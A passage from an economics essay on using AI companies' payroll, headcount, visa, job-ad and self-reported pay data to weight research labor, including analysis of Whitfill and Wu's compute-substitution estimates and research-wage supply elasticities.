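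Anthropic's hiring has been uneven. According to Contrary Research, chief executive Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, after which the company deliberately slowed its hiring. The headcount of 940 at the end of that year suggests that hiring nearly stopped for a while. If most of the later growth came in 2026, the company started that year with fewer than 2,530 people, and the average cost per employee over the nine months was higher than $1.71 million.

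The choice of headcount matters even more for earlier years. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during what appears to have been 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Dividing Anthropic's payroll for that year by the January headcount of 85 would give an average 3.5 times as high as dividing it by the later headcount of 300.

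The error does not affect measured growth in average pay if a company always hires at the same rate, but it does if the company triples its staff one year and pauses hiring the next.

Retirement records provide a check on headcounts. American employers with a retirement savings plan generally file a yearly return with the number of participants at the start and end of the year. Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025) is the 2024 return for a plan that took effect in January 2022. Such returns can show how quickly a workforce grew before a company published any accounts. But they come out late, and the number of participants can differ from the number of employees, because a plan may exclude staff abroad and include people who left years ago but kept their savings in it.

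### Why the company average is not a researcher's pay

Even if the headcount is right, $1.45 million is the average cost of an Anthropic employee, and researchers could cost much more. Suppose 30% of the staff are researchers and each costs three times as much as a colleague in another job. Researchers would then cost $2.72 million each and everyone else $0.91 million. If half the staff are researchers and each costs one and a half times as much as a colleague, the figures are $1.74 million and $1.16 million. Both cases give the same company average, so the published totals don't show which is closer to the truth.

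The average can also change even if nobody's pay changes. If Anthropic hired a thousand salespeople at $0.5 million each, its average cost per employee would fall from $1.45 million to about $1.28 million. An analyst who used this average to deflate research spending would conclude that research labor had become 11% cheaper.

A few very highly paid people can raise the average. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must publish tax returns that name their highest-paid staff. The New York Times reported in 2018 that, according to OpenAI's return for 2016, it paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, who joined that March, more than $800,000. OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on salaries and benefits for 52 employees, an average of about $135,000. Without those two researchers, the average falls to about $86,000. Some of the others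 had also worked there for only part of the year, so $86,000 is not a typical salary either.

Unusually, these returns give researchers' names alongside their pay, so an analyst could compare each researcher's pay with their work. But they list only the people at the top, and they became much less useful after 2019, when OpenAI moved most of its staff to a for-profit company.

### British subsidiaries, Chinese companies and researchers inside larger groups

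British company accounts avoid the problem of the headcount date because all but the smaller companies have to publish their average number of employees over the year alongside their wage bill. Press reports of the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary give an average of 110 staff, £87 million in wages and £168 million in share awards. If the two amounts don't overlap, each employee cost an average of £2.3 million, of which £0.8 million was wages.

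At 2025 exchange rates this is roughly $3 million, about twice the estimate for Anthropic. The two figures cover different years, and a subsidiary of 110 people may have a very different mix of jobs from a whole company, so the figures don't show that OpenAI pays twice as much for the same work. In a group that small, a dozen senior researchers with large share awards could account for much of the average. The accounts are more useful for tracking pay at the same subsidiary over time, as long as the parent company doesn't move teams in or out of it.

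Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, began as a British company, and its accounts go back further. The New York Times reported in 2017 that DeepMind's staff costs for 2016 were $138 million as it expanded to 400 employees, or $345,000 per employee. This average is too low because DeepMind had fewer than 400 employees for part of the year. DeepMind sold little to outside customers, so a larger share of its staff probably worked on research than at a company like today's OpenAI. The accounts are harder to interpret after 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in the United States. The British accounts leave out people in the merged laboratory whom Google employs elsewhere.

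OpenAI's company-wide accounts show why total spending is a poor substitute for payroll. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which supplies much of its computing. An analyst who assumed that staff costs rose and fell in proportion to that total would mostly be measuring OpenAI's compute purchases, and much of that compute serves customers.

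The prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, contain data better suited to measuring research input. They divide employees by function, with about three-quarters of the staff at each company in research and development, and they separate staff costs from computing costs within research spending. An analyst can therefore calculate the average cost per research employee and the share of research spending that goes to staff. Both companies hire mostly in China, where the labor market is different, so their pay is a weak guide to what it costs to employ researchers in San Francisco. Changes in the staff share of research spending might be more applicable to other companies than the pay figures are.

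AI researchers' pay is harder to identify in the accounts of larger corporate groups. The AI company xAI belongs to SpaceX, so the group's staff costs also include the pay of people who build rockets and satellites. Meta has about 67,000 employees, so doubling the pay of a few hundred AI researchers might be hard to see in its total wage bill.

### Visa filings and job advertisements

Government visa records are useful because they cover individual jobs. Before hiring a foreign professional on an H-1B visa, an American employer must file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the employer's name, the job title, the place of work and the wage offered. The records cover many employers and go back many years.

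The wage in these records is essentially base salary, without shares or most bonuses. At Anthropic, everything other than shares made up 37% of personnel cost in the third quarter of 2026, and base salary was only part of that. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, wages were about a third of the total. Visa filings would therefore miss well over half of what these companies spend on an average employee, and probably more for senior researchers. If pay in shares has grown faster than salaries, the filings understate the growth of pay as well as its level.

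The applications also cover only some of the staff. They leave out citizens and permanent residents, and prominent foreign researchers often come on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which doesn't require this application. The number of applications is a poor measure of the number of workers, because an employer may file one application for several jobs, file again when a worker moves to another city or extends a visa, or file for someone who ends up working elsewhere.

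Job titles are little help in sorting these workers into grades, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers of very different seniority. Many applications include one of four official wage levels, based on the experience and responsibility the job requires. An analyst could use these as rough grades, but the highest level includes both experienced engineers and people who lead the training of new models.

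The filings may be more useful for measuring the price of ordinary technical labor than its quantity. An analyst could follow the base salary of a software engineer at a fixed wage level over several years and across many employers, and use it as the outside wage by which to divide an AI company's payroll. The drawback is that the payroll includes shares, which the wage leaves out.

Job advertisements cover both citizens and foreigners. Since 2023, California has required employers with at least 15 staff to include a pay range in each advertisement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. Advertisements also describe the work, so an analyst can tell whether a job involves training models or selling them, which isn't possible with the company accounts.

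The salary ranges in job advertisements, like visa filings, leave out shares. They are also often wide, because a company may use one advertisement for candidates of different seniority. If the range for a research job goes from $300,000 to $500,000 in one year and from $300,000 to $700,000 in the next, the midpoint rises by a quarter. The company may be paying more for the same people, or it may have opened the job to more senior ones, and the advertisement doesn't show who was hired or what salary they accepted. The number of advertisements is also a poor measure of hiring, because one advertisement can fill many jobs over several months and companies approach the best-known researchers privately.

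### What employees report about themselves

Websites such as Levels.fyi collect pay figures from employees, usually with the company, job, grade, experience, salary, bonus and yearly value of shares. The format is close to what a wage-weighted index needs, because it gives total compensation by grade, which an analyst could combine with an estimate of how many people work in each grade.

The people who report their pay to these sites are not a random sample of staff. Someone comparing job offers has more reason to use such a site than someone settled in a job, and new offers may be higher or lower than the pay of existing staff. Researchers with exceptional packages have good reason not to report them, because the company, job and grade can be enough to identify them. The sites' averages therefore probably miss the very top of the distribution, where a large part of the money goes. Some grades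 at smaller companies may have only a handful of reports, so one entry can move the average.

Sites also keep old reports in their averages. If a site averages a year of reports while pay rises 50% a year, the typical report is six months old and the average is about 18% below current pay. A constant percentage gap would not distort measured growth, but the gap widens when pay growth speeds up, so the site understates growth when an analyst most needs an accurate price.

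Reported share values can also be out of date. One employee may enter what an award was worth when they joined, while another at the same company uses the latest price. For a private company, the latest price may be months old. When Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, employees could immediately update the value of their awards, with no change in their work or in the number of shares they held.

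These records differ in the pay and the people they cover:

| Record | Pay included | People included | Main problem for measuring research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filing, as reported | Wages, bonuses, benefits, employer taxes and shares | All staff, about 5,300 in September 2026 | Combines researchers with everyone else |
| Retirement-plan returns | None | Members of the plan | Late, and members are not all current staff |
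| British subsidiary accounts | Wages and share awards | Average staff of the subsidiary over the year | Covers part of a company, with an unknown mix of jobs |
| Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses | Staff costs within research spending | Research and development staff | Mostly reflects pay in China |
| OpenAI's nonprofit returns | Total pay of top staff, and total payroll | Named individuals, and all staff as a group | Of little use after 2019 |
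| Visa filings | Base salary | Foreign staff on certain visas | No shares, and applications are not hires |
| Job advertisements | Salary range | Jobs open to applicants | No shares, and no record of who took the job |
| Self-reported pay sites | Salary, bonus and shares | Volunteers | Unrepresentative, and slow to follow changes in pay |

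## Whether pay equals a researcher's marginal contribution

Even an analyst with complete records of what AI companies pay each grade of researcher would need a reason to think that pay follows contribution. The usual argument has five premises:

1. The company gets its research done at the lowest possible cost.
2. It can hire as many people as it wants at the going rate.
3. It can tell how much each person contributes.
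4. It pays for research progress, and not for revenue or prestige.
5. Money is the only reward researchers get from the job.

### What lowest cost implies

Suppose a company uses L1 senior researchers at a wage of w1, L2 junior researchers at w2, and an amount E of compute for experiments at a price of p. If it gets a given amount of research R at the lowest cost, then:

w1 = μ × MP1

w2 = μ × MP2

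p = μ × MPE

MP is marginal product, and μ, the cost of one more unit of research, is the same in all three equations. If the last senior researcher hired cost $1 million and added 6 units of research, while the last junior cost $0.5 million and added 2, the company could replace two juniors with one senior and get 2 more units for the same money. It would keep switching until switching no longer added research.

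Dividing the first equation by the second removes μ:

w1 / w2 = MP1 / MP2

A wage-weighted labor index needs only this ratio, so the analyst doesn't have to know what a unit of research is worth in dollars or whether the company does too much or too little research.

The same equations give the weights for people and chips together. The seniors' share of research spending is w1 × L1 divided by the total. Replacing each price with μ times a marginal product makes μ cancel:

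S1 = (MP1 × L1) / (MP1 × L1 + MP2 × L2 + MPE × E)

If doubling every input doubles research, the denominator equals R by Euler's theorem. The share is then MP1 × L1 / R, which is the percentage rise in research from 1% more seniors, or the elasticity. Because the share equals the elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues can use spending shares as weights.

The derivation treats w1 as the full cost of one more senior researcher. If the company has to raise everyone's pay to attract her, she costs more than her own salary, and her salary understates her marginal product. Similarly, p has to be the cost of one more unit of compute. The high profit margin of the chip designer Nvidia is not a problem here, because AI companies pay it on every chip. Bulk discounts and shortages are a bigger problem, because they make the listed rental price differ from the cost of one more chip.

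### When every wage is off by the same factor

Suppose all researchers earn k times what the equations imply, while compute costs exactly what it should. The ratio w1 / w2 stays the same because k cancels, so the weights within labor are still correct. Labor's weight against compute is wrong, however. If s is labor's true elasticity, its share of spending is:

S = k × s / (k × s + 1 − s)

A constant error in total research input doesn't affect its growth rate, but a constant error in wages alone does, because it changes how much the growth of staff counts relative to the growth of compute. The error in measured growth is (S − s) × (gL − gE), where gL and gE are the growth rates of labor and compute. For example, suppose labor's true elasticity is 0.4, staff double in a year, experimental compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency triples:

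| Pay relative to the correct wage (k) | Labor's share of spending | Measured growth in research input | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.36 times | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40% | 3.03 times | 0.99 |
| 2 | 57% | 2.69 times | 1.11 |
| 4 | 73% | 2.42 times | 1.25 |

If researchers always earn twice their marginal contribution, r comes out too high, because the slower-growing input gets too much weight. An analyst who mistakes raises for extra labor gets an r that is too low. Both errors can occur together, so we can't tell which way r is wrong just from knowing that AI researchers are overpaid. If staff and compute grow at the same rate, k has no effect on r.

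### Telling who contributed what

A company knows much more about its researchers' work than outsiders do, but it may still struggle to divide the credit among them. A new model can combine dozens of changes by different people, and some of the most useful work shows that an idea fails.

Random mistakes about individuals matter little if the company is right on average about each grade. Consistently overrating something visible, such as fame, matters more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a complaint of this kind about Meta's 2025 offers to AI researchers, saying that a person whose name Mark Zuckerberg hits with a dart shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague (Fortune, 2025). Amodei was competing for the same people, so he had a reason to call the offers arbitrary, and he gave no measure of anyone's contribution.

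According to Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*, Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level that determines their compensation and refuses to negotiate the level. This reduces the effect of bargaining skill on pay, but it also means that pay doesn't reflect differences in contribution within a level. Suppose ten people at one level earn $1 million each, and one of them contributes as much as five of the others. If that person leaves, the level's payroll falls by 10%, but its total contribution falls by 5/14, or about 36%. Anthropic's pay could therefore be a reasonable guide to the average contribution at each level while understating what the company would lose if its best people left.

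### Private gains and scientific progress

A company has reason to pay for what a discovery earns it, which may differ from what the discovery adds to AI software. Suppose five companies each spend $2 billion a year on training, and a researcher at one of them finds a way to get the same results with 5% less compute. If her employer keeps the method secret, it saves $100 million a year and gains an advantage over its rivals. If it publishes the method, it still saves $100 million but loses the advantage, and the other four save $400 million between them. The secret is worth more to the employer, although the published method saves the field five times as much. If her pay followed her employer's gain, weighting researchers by pay would give her more weight when the method was kept secret, even though it did less for the field.

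This matters less if the analyst is studying the efficiency of a single company's software, because savings at other companies then don't count. But the analyst would have to include the ideas the company gets from outsiders, which don't appear in its payroll.

Secrets also leak. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) note that ideas spread through publications and rumors, and that companies can train on the output of a rival's model. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A secret that leaks quickly is worth less to the company, and its value to the field is closer to that of a published idea.

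The gap between private and scientific value distorts estimates of growth only if it changes over time. It may have widened, because leading AI companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, which the company had described in much more detail for earlier models. If discoveries now spread less, a dollar of pay buys less progress for the field than it used to, and pay-based measures overstate the growth of research input.

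Some research also earns money without improving training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An engineer who cut that bill by 1% would save almost $400 million a year. The saving would add as much to profits whether it came from training models or from answering customers, but only cheaper training raises algorithmic efficiency as Cunningham and colleagues define it. A famous researcher may also be worth a high salary because the name attracts investors and recruits, even if someone less famous would do the work equally well.

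### Scientists who accept less money

Many researchers care about more than pay, so their pay can be a misleading measure of what they contribute. It is hard to find out how much money they give up for other rewards. Comparing the salaries of people in different jobs doesn't show this, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more scientific freedom.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, dealt with this by comparing different job offers to the same person. He collected offers made to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had more than one before they accepted a job. In simplified form, he estimated:

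ln(salary offered to person i by employer j) = ability of i + b × scientific freedom at j

The ability term covers everything about a person that raises all of their offers, so b reflects only differences between offers to the same biologist. Stern found that b was negative, meaning that employers who offered more science offered less money. The result held when he left out academic jobs. Economists usually put the discount for permission to publish at about a quarter of salary.

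The result depends on comparing offers to the same person. Suppose a strong biologist has offers of $75,000 with permission to publish and $100,000 without it, and a weaker one has offers of $45,000 and $60,000 on the same terms. If the strong biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that doesn't, their recorded salaries are $75,000 and $60,000. The job that allows publishing then seems to pay 25% more, although each biologist was offered 25% less for a job that allowed it.

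Some AI companies offer their mission as a reward instead of, or as well as, permission to publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks candidates a blunt question about money and the mission. According to Fortune (2026), it asks how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted answering that they wouldn't be happy. Anthropic seems to expect people to differ in how much they care about money, but the question doesn't measure how much less pay they would accept. Candidates also have good reason to give the answer they think the company wants. Estimating the discount would require a study like Stern's, using the competing offers that AI researchers receive.

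Within a single company, such a discount may do little to distort pay as a weight. If the company can hire freely at the lower rate, it keeps hiring until the last researcher adds only as much as she costs, so her pay still matches her marginal product there. The discount causes errors when an analyst adds up payrolls from several companies or years. A researcher who earns $750,000 at a company whose mission she values might earn $1 million elsewhere, and moving would raise her weight in measured research labor by a third. Similarly, if a company stops letting its staff publish and has to make up for a 25% discount, pay rises by a third with no extra work. If this takes three years, payroll growth overstates labor growth by about 0.10 log points a year.

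The discount can also distort weights within a company if it differs between people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed in how much they could publish. The extra pay they required to give up publishing varied widely, and some seemed to see publishing as a burden. More able scientists required more because they cared more about publishing. Suppose a company that allows publishing negotiates separately with each researcher. A star who could earn $1.2 million elsewhere accepts 30% less, and a colleague who could earn $400,000 accepts 10% less. Their pay is then $840,000 and $360,000, so the star counts as 2.3 colleagues instead of 3. The jobs in the survey were hypothetical, however, and respondents may have asked for more than they would insist on in a real negotiation.

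Sauermann and Roach also point out that publications can help scientists earn more later, so part of the discount may be an investment, as when a new graduate accepts lower pay to work with better colleagues.

### An estimate built on AI wages

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) relies more heavily on wages than any other study of AI research. It examines whether researchers can substitute for the compute used in experiments. If they can, an automated workforce could keep improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, a shortage of compute would hold back progress.

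They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes cost raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 0, the company uses them in fixed proportions whatever they cost. Whitfill and Wu estimated:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

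K is research compute, H is headcount, w is average pay and p is the price of compute. The equation and the wage weights both come from the conditions for minimizing cost, so the study assumes that AI companies meet those conditions and doesn't test whether they do. If every wage is off by the same constant factor, the error changes the constant term but not σ.

The value of σ also affects how long an analyst can use one year's cost shares as weights. If the price of compute halves and σ is 1, people and compute keep the same shares of research spending. If σ is 2.58, companies use six times as much compute per researcher, and spending on compute triples relative to spending on people, so the old weights would soon be out of date.

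The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The regressions use 27 firm-years (one company in one year), although the years Whitfill and Wu list for the four companies add up to 25. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include all staff, so the method works only if researchers remain a constant share of staff.

Whitfill and Wu had DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. For those 13 firm-years, they calculated pay by dividing total staff spending by headcount. For the rest, they looked for the salary of a mid-level researcher at each company in job advertisements, visa records, news reports and pay websites, and assumed that salary was 40% of total compensation.

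Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total compensation, and note that the exact percentage makes no difference as long as it is constant. But their figures for OpenAI's pay come from accounts up to 2018 and from salary estimates afterward, so a wrong percentage creates a false jump between the two. If salary was 60% of compensation in 2019, the 40% assumption overstates that year's pay by half. The percentage would also not be constant if stock made up a growing share of pay.

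The estimate of research compute is even rougher. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as each company's published models, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs made up only 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). At OpenAI, the rest of that compute therefore cost more than nine times as much as the final runs, instead of a third as much. The gap in actual computation is smaller than the gap in spending because experiments use chips less efficiently. A constant error would again leave σ unchanged in the simple version of the model, but nobody knows whether the ratio of research compute to training compute was constant over a decade.

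Whitfill and Wu estimated two versions of the model. One uses research compute as it stands. The other assumes that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the latest models, so that each useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. It measures research compute by how many such experiments it would pay for, which adds the compute used for training to the regression. The results were:

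| Data or method | Firm-years | σ with compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local skilled wages as a substitute for AI pay differences | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimates point to opposite conclusions about whether researchers can replace compute. A σ of 2.58 means that they can do so easily, while a σ close to zero means that they hardly can. The lower estimate is −0.10, and although the model doesn't allow negative values, zero is well within the margin of error. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative estimates as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is generous to the version with different compute prices, where the estimate is 0.89 instead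 of 2.58. This is below 1, but too close to it to show which side the true value is on.

The two versions disagree mainly because they treat compute differently. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per person, which looks like substitution. But the models also grew, so near-full-size experiments became more expensive, and companies didn't replace them with people. Poor wage data probably don't explain the disagreement, since DeepMind has the best pay records and the results for DeepMind alone show the same split.

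A further weakness of the frontier version is that its outcome, ln(K / H), already contains the training compute that the regression adds as a control, because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute. Controlling for training compute therefore leaves only headcount to explain. The estimate of −0.10 shows that companies with similar training compute had about the same number of staff whether relative pay was high or low, but it gives no independent information about how many experiments they ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong because they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

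### Guessed contributions against actual spending

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, doubted that AI companies' spending reflects marginal products at all. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by about 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. These guesses imply elasticities of about 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for compute, a ratio of roughly 2.5. If cost shares equaled elasticities, Anthropic would spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. Kwa put the actual spending ratio at around 0.28, about one-ninth of that.

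Whitfill replied with the figures he considered the best available. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. That ratio would reduce the gap to about 3.6 if Kwa's guesses about Anthropic also apply to OpenAI.

Both numbers in that ratio are uncertain. Epoch AI explains that the $1 billion was an accounting figure that spread the cost over several years, and estimates that OpenAI actually incurred about $2 billion of research compute expenses in 2024. OpenAI also reportedly spent $3 billion on what it called training compute, and outsiders don't know how it separated the two. Epoch AI therefore combines them into $5 billion for research and development, of which final training runs took only about $500 million. Salaries, meanwhile, leave out shares. On Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salary is 40% of compensation, staff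 cost $1.75 billion. The gap depends heavily on these choices:

| Cost of staff | Compute included | Staff cost / compute cost | Gap from Kwa's 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $1 billion, as reported | 0.70 | 3.6 times |
| $0.7 billion | $2 billion, as incurred in 2024 | 0.35 | 7.1 times |
| $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion, all but final training runs | 0.16 | 16 times |
| $1.75 billion | $4.5 billion, all but final training runs | 0.39 | 6.4 times |

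In every row, researchers get less weight based on spending than they do in Kwa's guesses. These figures suggest that AI researchers earn too little for what they contribute, compared with what companies pay for chips, contrary to the common complaint that they earn too much. At Whitfill's ratio of 0.7, labor gets 41% of the weight in research input, whereas Kwa's guesses would give it 71%. If staff double while compute quadruples, research input grows by a factor of 3.0 with the 41% weight and 2.4 with the 71% weight.

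If Kwa's guesses are right, companies could get more research for their money by spending less on chips and more on people. He suggested several reasons they might not. The time colleagues spend training and managing a new researcher may cost the company more than her pay. Companies may not pay the market price for compute they get through partnerships, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic. They may also buy chips to earn revenue, or to have them ready for automated research. Whitfill agreed that costs might not rise in proportion to staff or compute, and that this would bias the estimate of σ.

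Hidden hiring costs would have to be very large to close the gap on their own. Even at a factor of 3.6, a researcher earning $1 million would have to cost the company another $2.6 million a year in other people's time and similar expenses. That might be possible for a while at a company that doubles its staff every year, but seems too much for an established one. Part of the gap could also come from Kwa's figure of 1.18 for doubling the chips, which would be too low if experiments are as important as the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model implies.

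Better estimates of these contributions would help more than further pay data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they propose a cheaper survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but from the people who decide how to divide the budget. Comparing the answers with the budget would show whether companies spend in line with what their managers believe.

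## Scarce researchers and growing compute budgets

Even if AI companies pay every researcher exactly what their work is worth to the company, pay can rise without any gain in researchers' skill or numbers. It can rise because companies have more money to spend on a slowly growing group of people, or because each company runs more chips, so the same improvement in software saves more money.

### More money for the same people

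David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, model the first case. Government and private companies share a fixed number of researchers, L, and the model has three equations:

L = LP + LG

G = w × LG

w = f(LP)

LP and LG are the numbers of private and public researchers, G is the government's research budget and w is the wage. The function f gives what the last private researcher adds, which falls as companies employ more researchers. The total number of researchers is fixed, so when its budget grows, the government hires researchers away from companies. The companies drop their least valuable projects, and the wage rises until it equals what the last remaining private researcher adds.

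Competition between AI companies can also raise research payroll without adding research labor. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers earning $1 million each. One company employs 400 and its rivals employ the other 600. The company then doubles its research payroll to $800 million, while its rivals keep theirs at $600 million. There is now $1.4 billion for the same 1,000 people, so each earns $1.4 million. The company's staff grows to 571 and its rivals' shrinks to 429. The field's payroll has risen by 40% with no increase in research labor, although nobody earns more than their work is worth to their employer.

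In practice the number of researchers can grow a little. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, η, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Since spending is pay times numbers:

growth of labor = η / (1 + η) × growth of spending

If η is 0, all the extra money goes into pay. If η is 1, half of the growth (in log points) goes into pay and half into labor.

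The elasticity for a whole field is much lower than for one employer, which can hire from its rivals. Lehr (2025) estimates that a firm would lose about 23% of its inventors if it cut their pay by 10%. On that estimate, a firm would have to raise pay by about 36% to double its number of inventors. The extra inventors may come from other firms, so the estimate doesn't show that research labor as a whole is easy to expand. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* found a similar pattern for research tax credits in American states. When a state made research 1% cheaper, research there rose by about 2.5% in the long run, and nearly all of the increase came from other states.

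### American research budgets and scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined whether US federal research spending had bid up the pay of scientists and engineers. He used data from 1968 to 1994 from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. David and Hall report his short-run elasticity as 0.22, with a standard error of 0.03, which means that a 10% larger federal research budget raised pay by about 2%.

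The increases were largest in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. This pattern makes it less likely that the estimate just reflects a general rise in engineers' pay.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high, because they count higher wages as more research. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went into salaries, but Goolsbee wrote only that "a significant fraction" did.

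An elasticity of 0.22 can support his conclusion because it refers to federal spending, which was only part of the total. The government's share of American research funding fell from about 60% to 36% over the period. If the share was half, a 1% increase in the federal budget raised total spending by 0.5%, provided companies didn't change theirs. Pay then rose by 0.44% for each 1% of extra total spending, which left 0.56% for additional labor.

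The effect on pay probably fades as more people train. Goolsbee didn't publish a long-run elasticity for wages, but he found that income responded less strongly to average research spending over the previous four years. David and Hall infer from this that the longer-run wage elasticity is about 0.10. On the same assumptions as before, 1% more total spending would then buy 0.8% more labor.

Later studies of other countries have mixed results. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, studied subsidies for business research in a group of OECD countries and found that spending rose by roughly 20% more than research employment. That implies about 0.83% more labor for each 1% increase in spending. The working-paper version gives a range of 20 to 30%, which would lower the figure to as little as 0.77%. They inferred the rise in pay from the gap between spending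 and employment, so some of that gap could be spending on extra equipment.

*Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) estimates how pay at Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004 responded to the fraction of research wages that a tax scheme covered. The estimated elasticity was 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run, so the effect on pay did not fade. However, in the paper's model, workers share in a subsidy to their own employer, which could happen even if researchers were plentiful.

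### What doubled spending buys in GATE

These estimates are for scientists and engineers in general, mostly decades ago. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, needs a figure for AI research because it measures effort on software by the money spent. Its equation for algorithmic efficiency has the same form as the Jones model, with spending in place of research input. It uses 0.4 as the exponent on human labor, based on Erdil and colleagues' work on the chess program Stockfish. It then multiplies this by about 0.35, the elasticity of research labor with respect to spending:

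0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

With an elasticity of 0.35, doubling research spending would increase labor by about 27% (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27) and pay per researcher by about 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57). The corresponding elasticity of supply, η, is about 0.54.

*GATE* gives no source for 0.35 and allows values from 0.25 to 1, so the estimates from other fields are a useful comparison:

| Setting | Extra labor from 1% more spending | Extra labor from doubled spending | Rise in pay |
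|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, lowest value in the model | 0.25% | 19% | 68% |
| AI research, central value in the model | 0.35% | 27% | 57% |
| American scientists, short run | 0.56% | 47% | 36% |
| American scientists, longer run | 0.80% | 74% | 15% |
| OECD business research | 0.83% | 78% | 12% |
| AI research, highest value in the model | 1% | 100% | 0% |

The central value for AI is well below the others. That could be right for a young field whose budgets have grown much faster than federal research spending ever did, since few people have the relevant experience and others need time to get it. It seems less plausible over a decade, because many software engineers and physicists could retrain in that time.

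The choice between labor and spending as the input has a large effect on the estimated returns to research, r. *GATE* starts from returns of 1.25 per unit of labor, which with λ = 0.4 gives a value of 0.32 for β, the exponent that determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. If spending is the input instead, r is 0.14 / 0.32, or about 0.44. Both numbers describe the same rate of discovery. An analyst who treats spending growth as labor growth would report 0.44 and conclude that returns were far below the threshold of 1.

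The lower exponent, 0.14, would be particularly misleading as a guide to automated research. It is low because extra money mostly raises the pay of scarce researchers, and that constraint would weaken if AI systems did the work. GATE states that spending becomes a more relevant measure as research depends less on human labor. But the exponent should then rise toward 0.4, since the same money would buy more additional work. It might not reach 0.4 if the chips needed to run the AI systems were also scarce.

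GATE also uses pay to set the initial level of spending. It assumes 50,000 AI researchers earning about $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year. This salary is far below what the leading AI companies pay, but the error affects only the constant θ, which the model adjusts to match the current rate of progress.

### Small differences in talent and large differences in pay

Pay can also rise when a person's work applies more widely. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why a few performers can earn far more than others who are almost as good. Most people would rather hear one excellent singer than several mediocre ones, and a recording lets the excellent singer reach millions of listeners for little more effort than reaching a hundred. Recordings therefore increase the best singer's income even if their singing doesn't improve. Software is also easy to reuse, so once a researcher has found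 a better training method, the company can use it on every chip it has.

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, turned this idea into a model of chief executives' pay. They rank firms by size, S, and executives by talent, T. An executive adds C × S × T to a firm's value, where C is a constant, so a given talent is worth more in a larger firm. Competition then matches the best executive with the largest firm, the second best with the second largest, and so on. For the executive at rank n, pay w satisfies:

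w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

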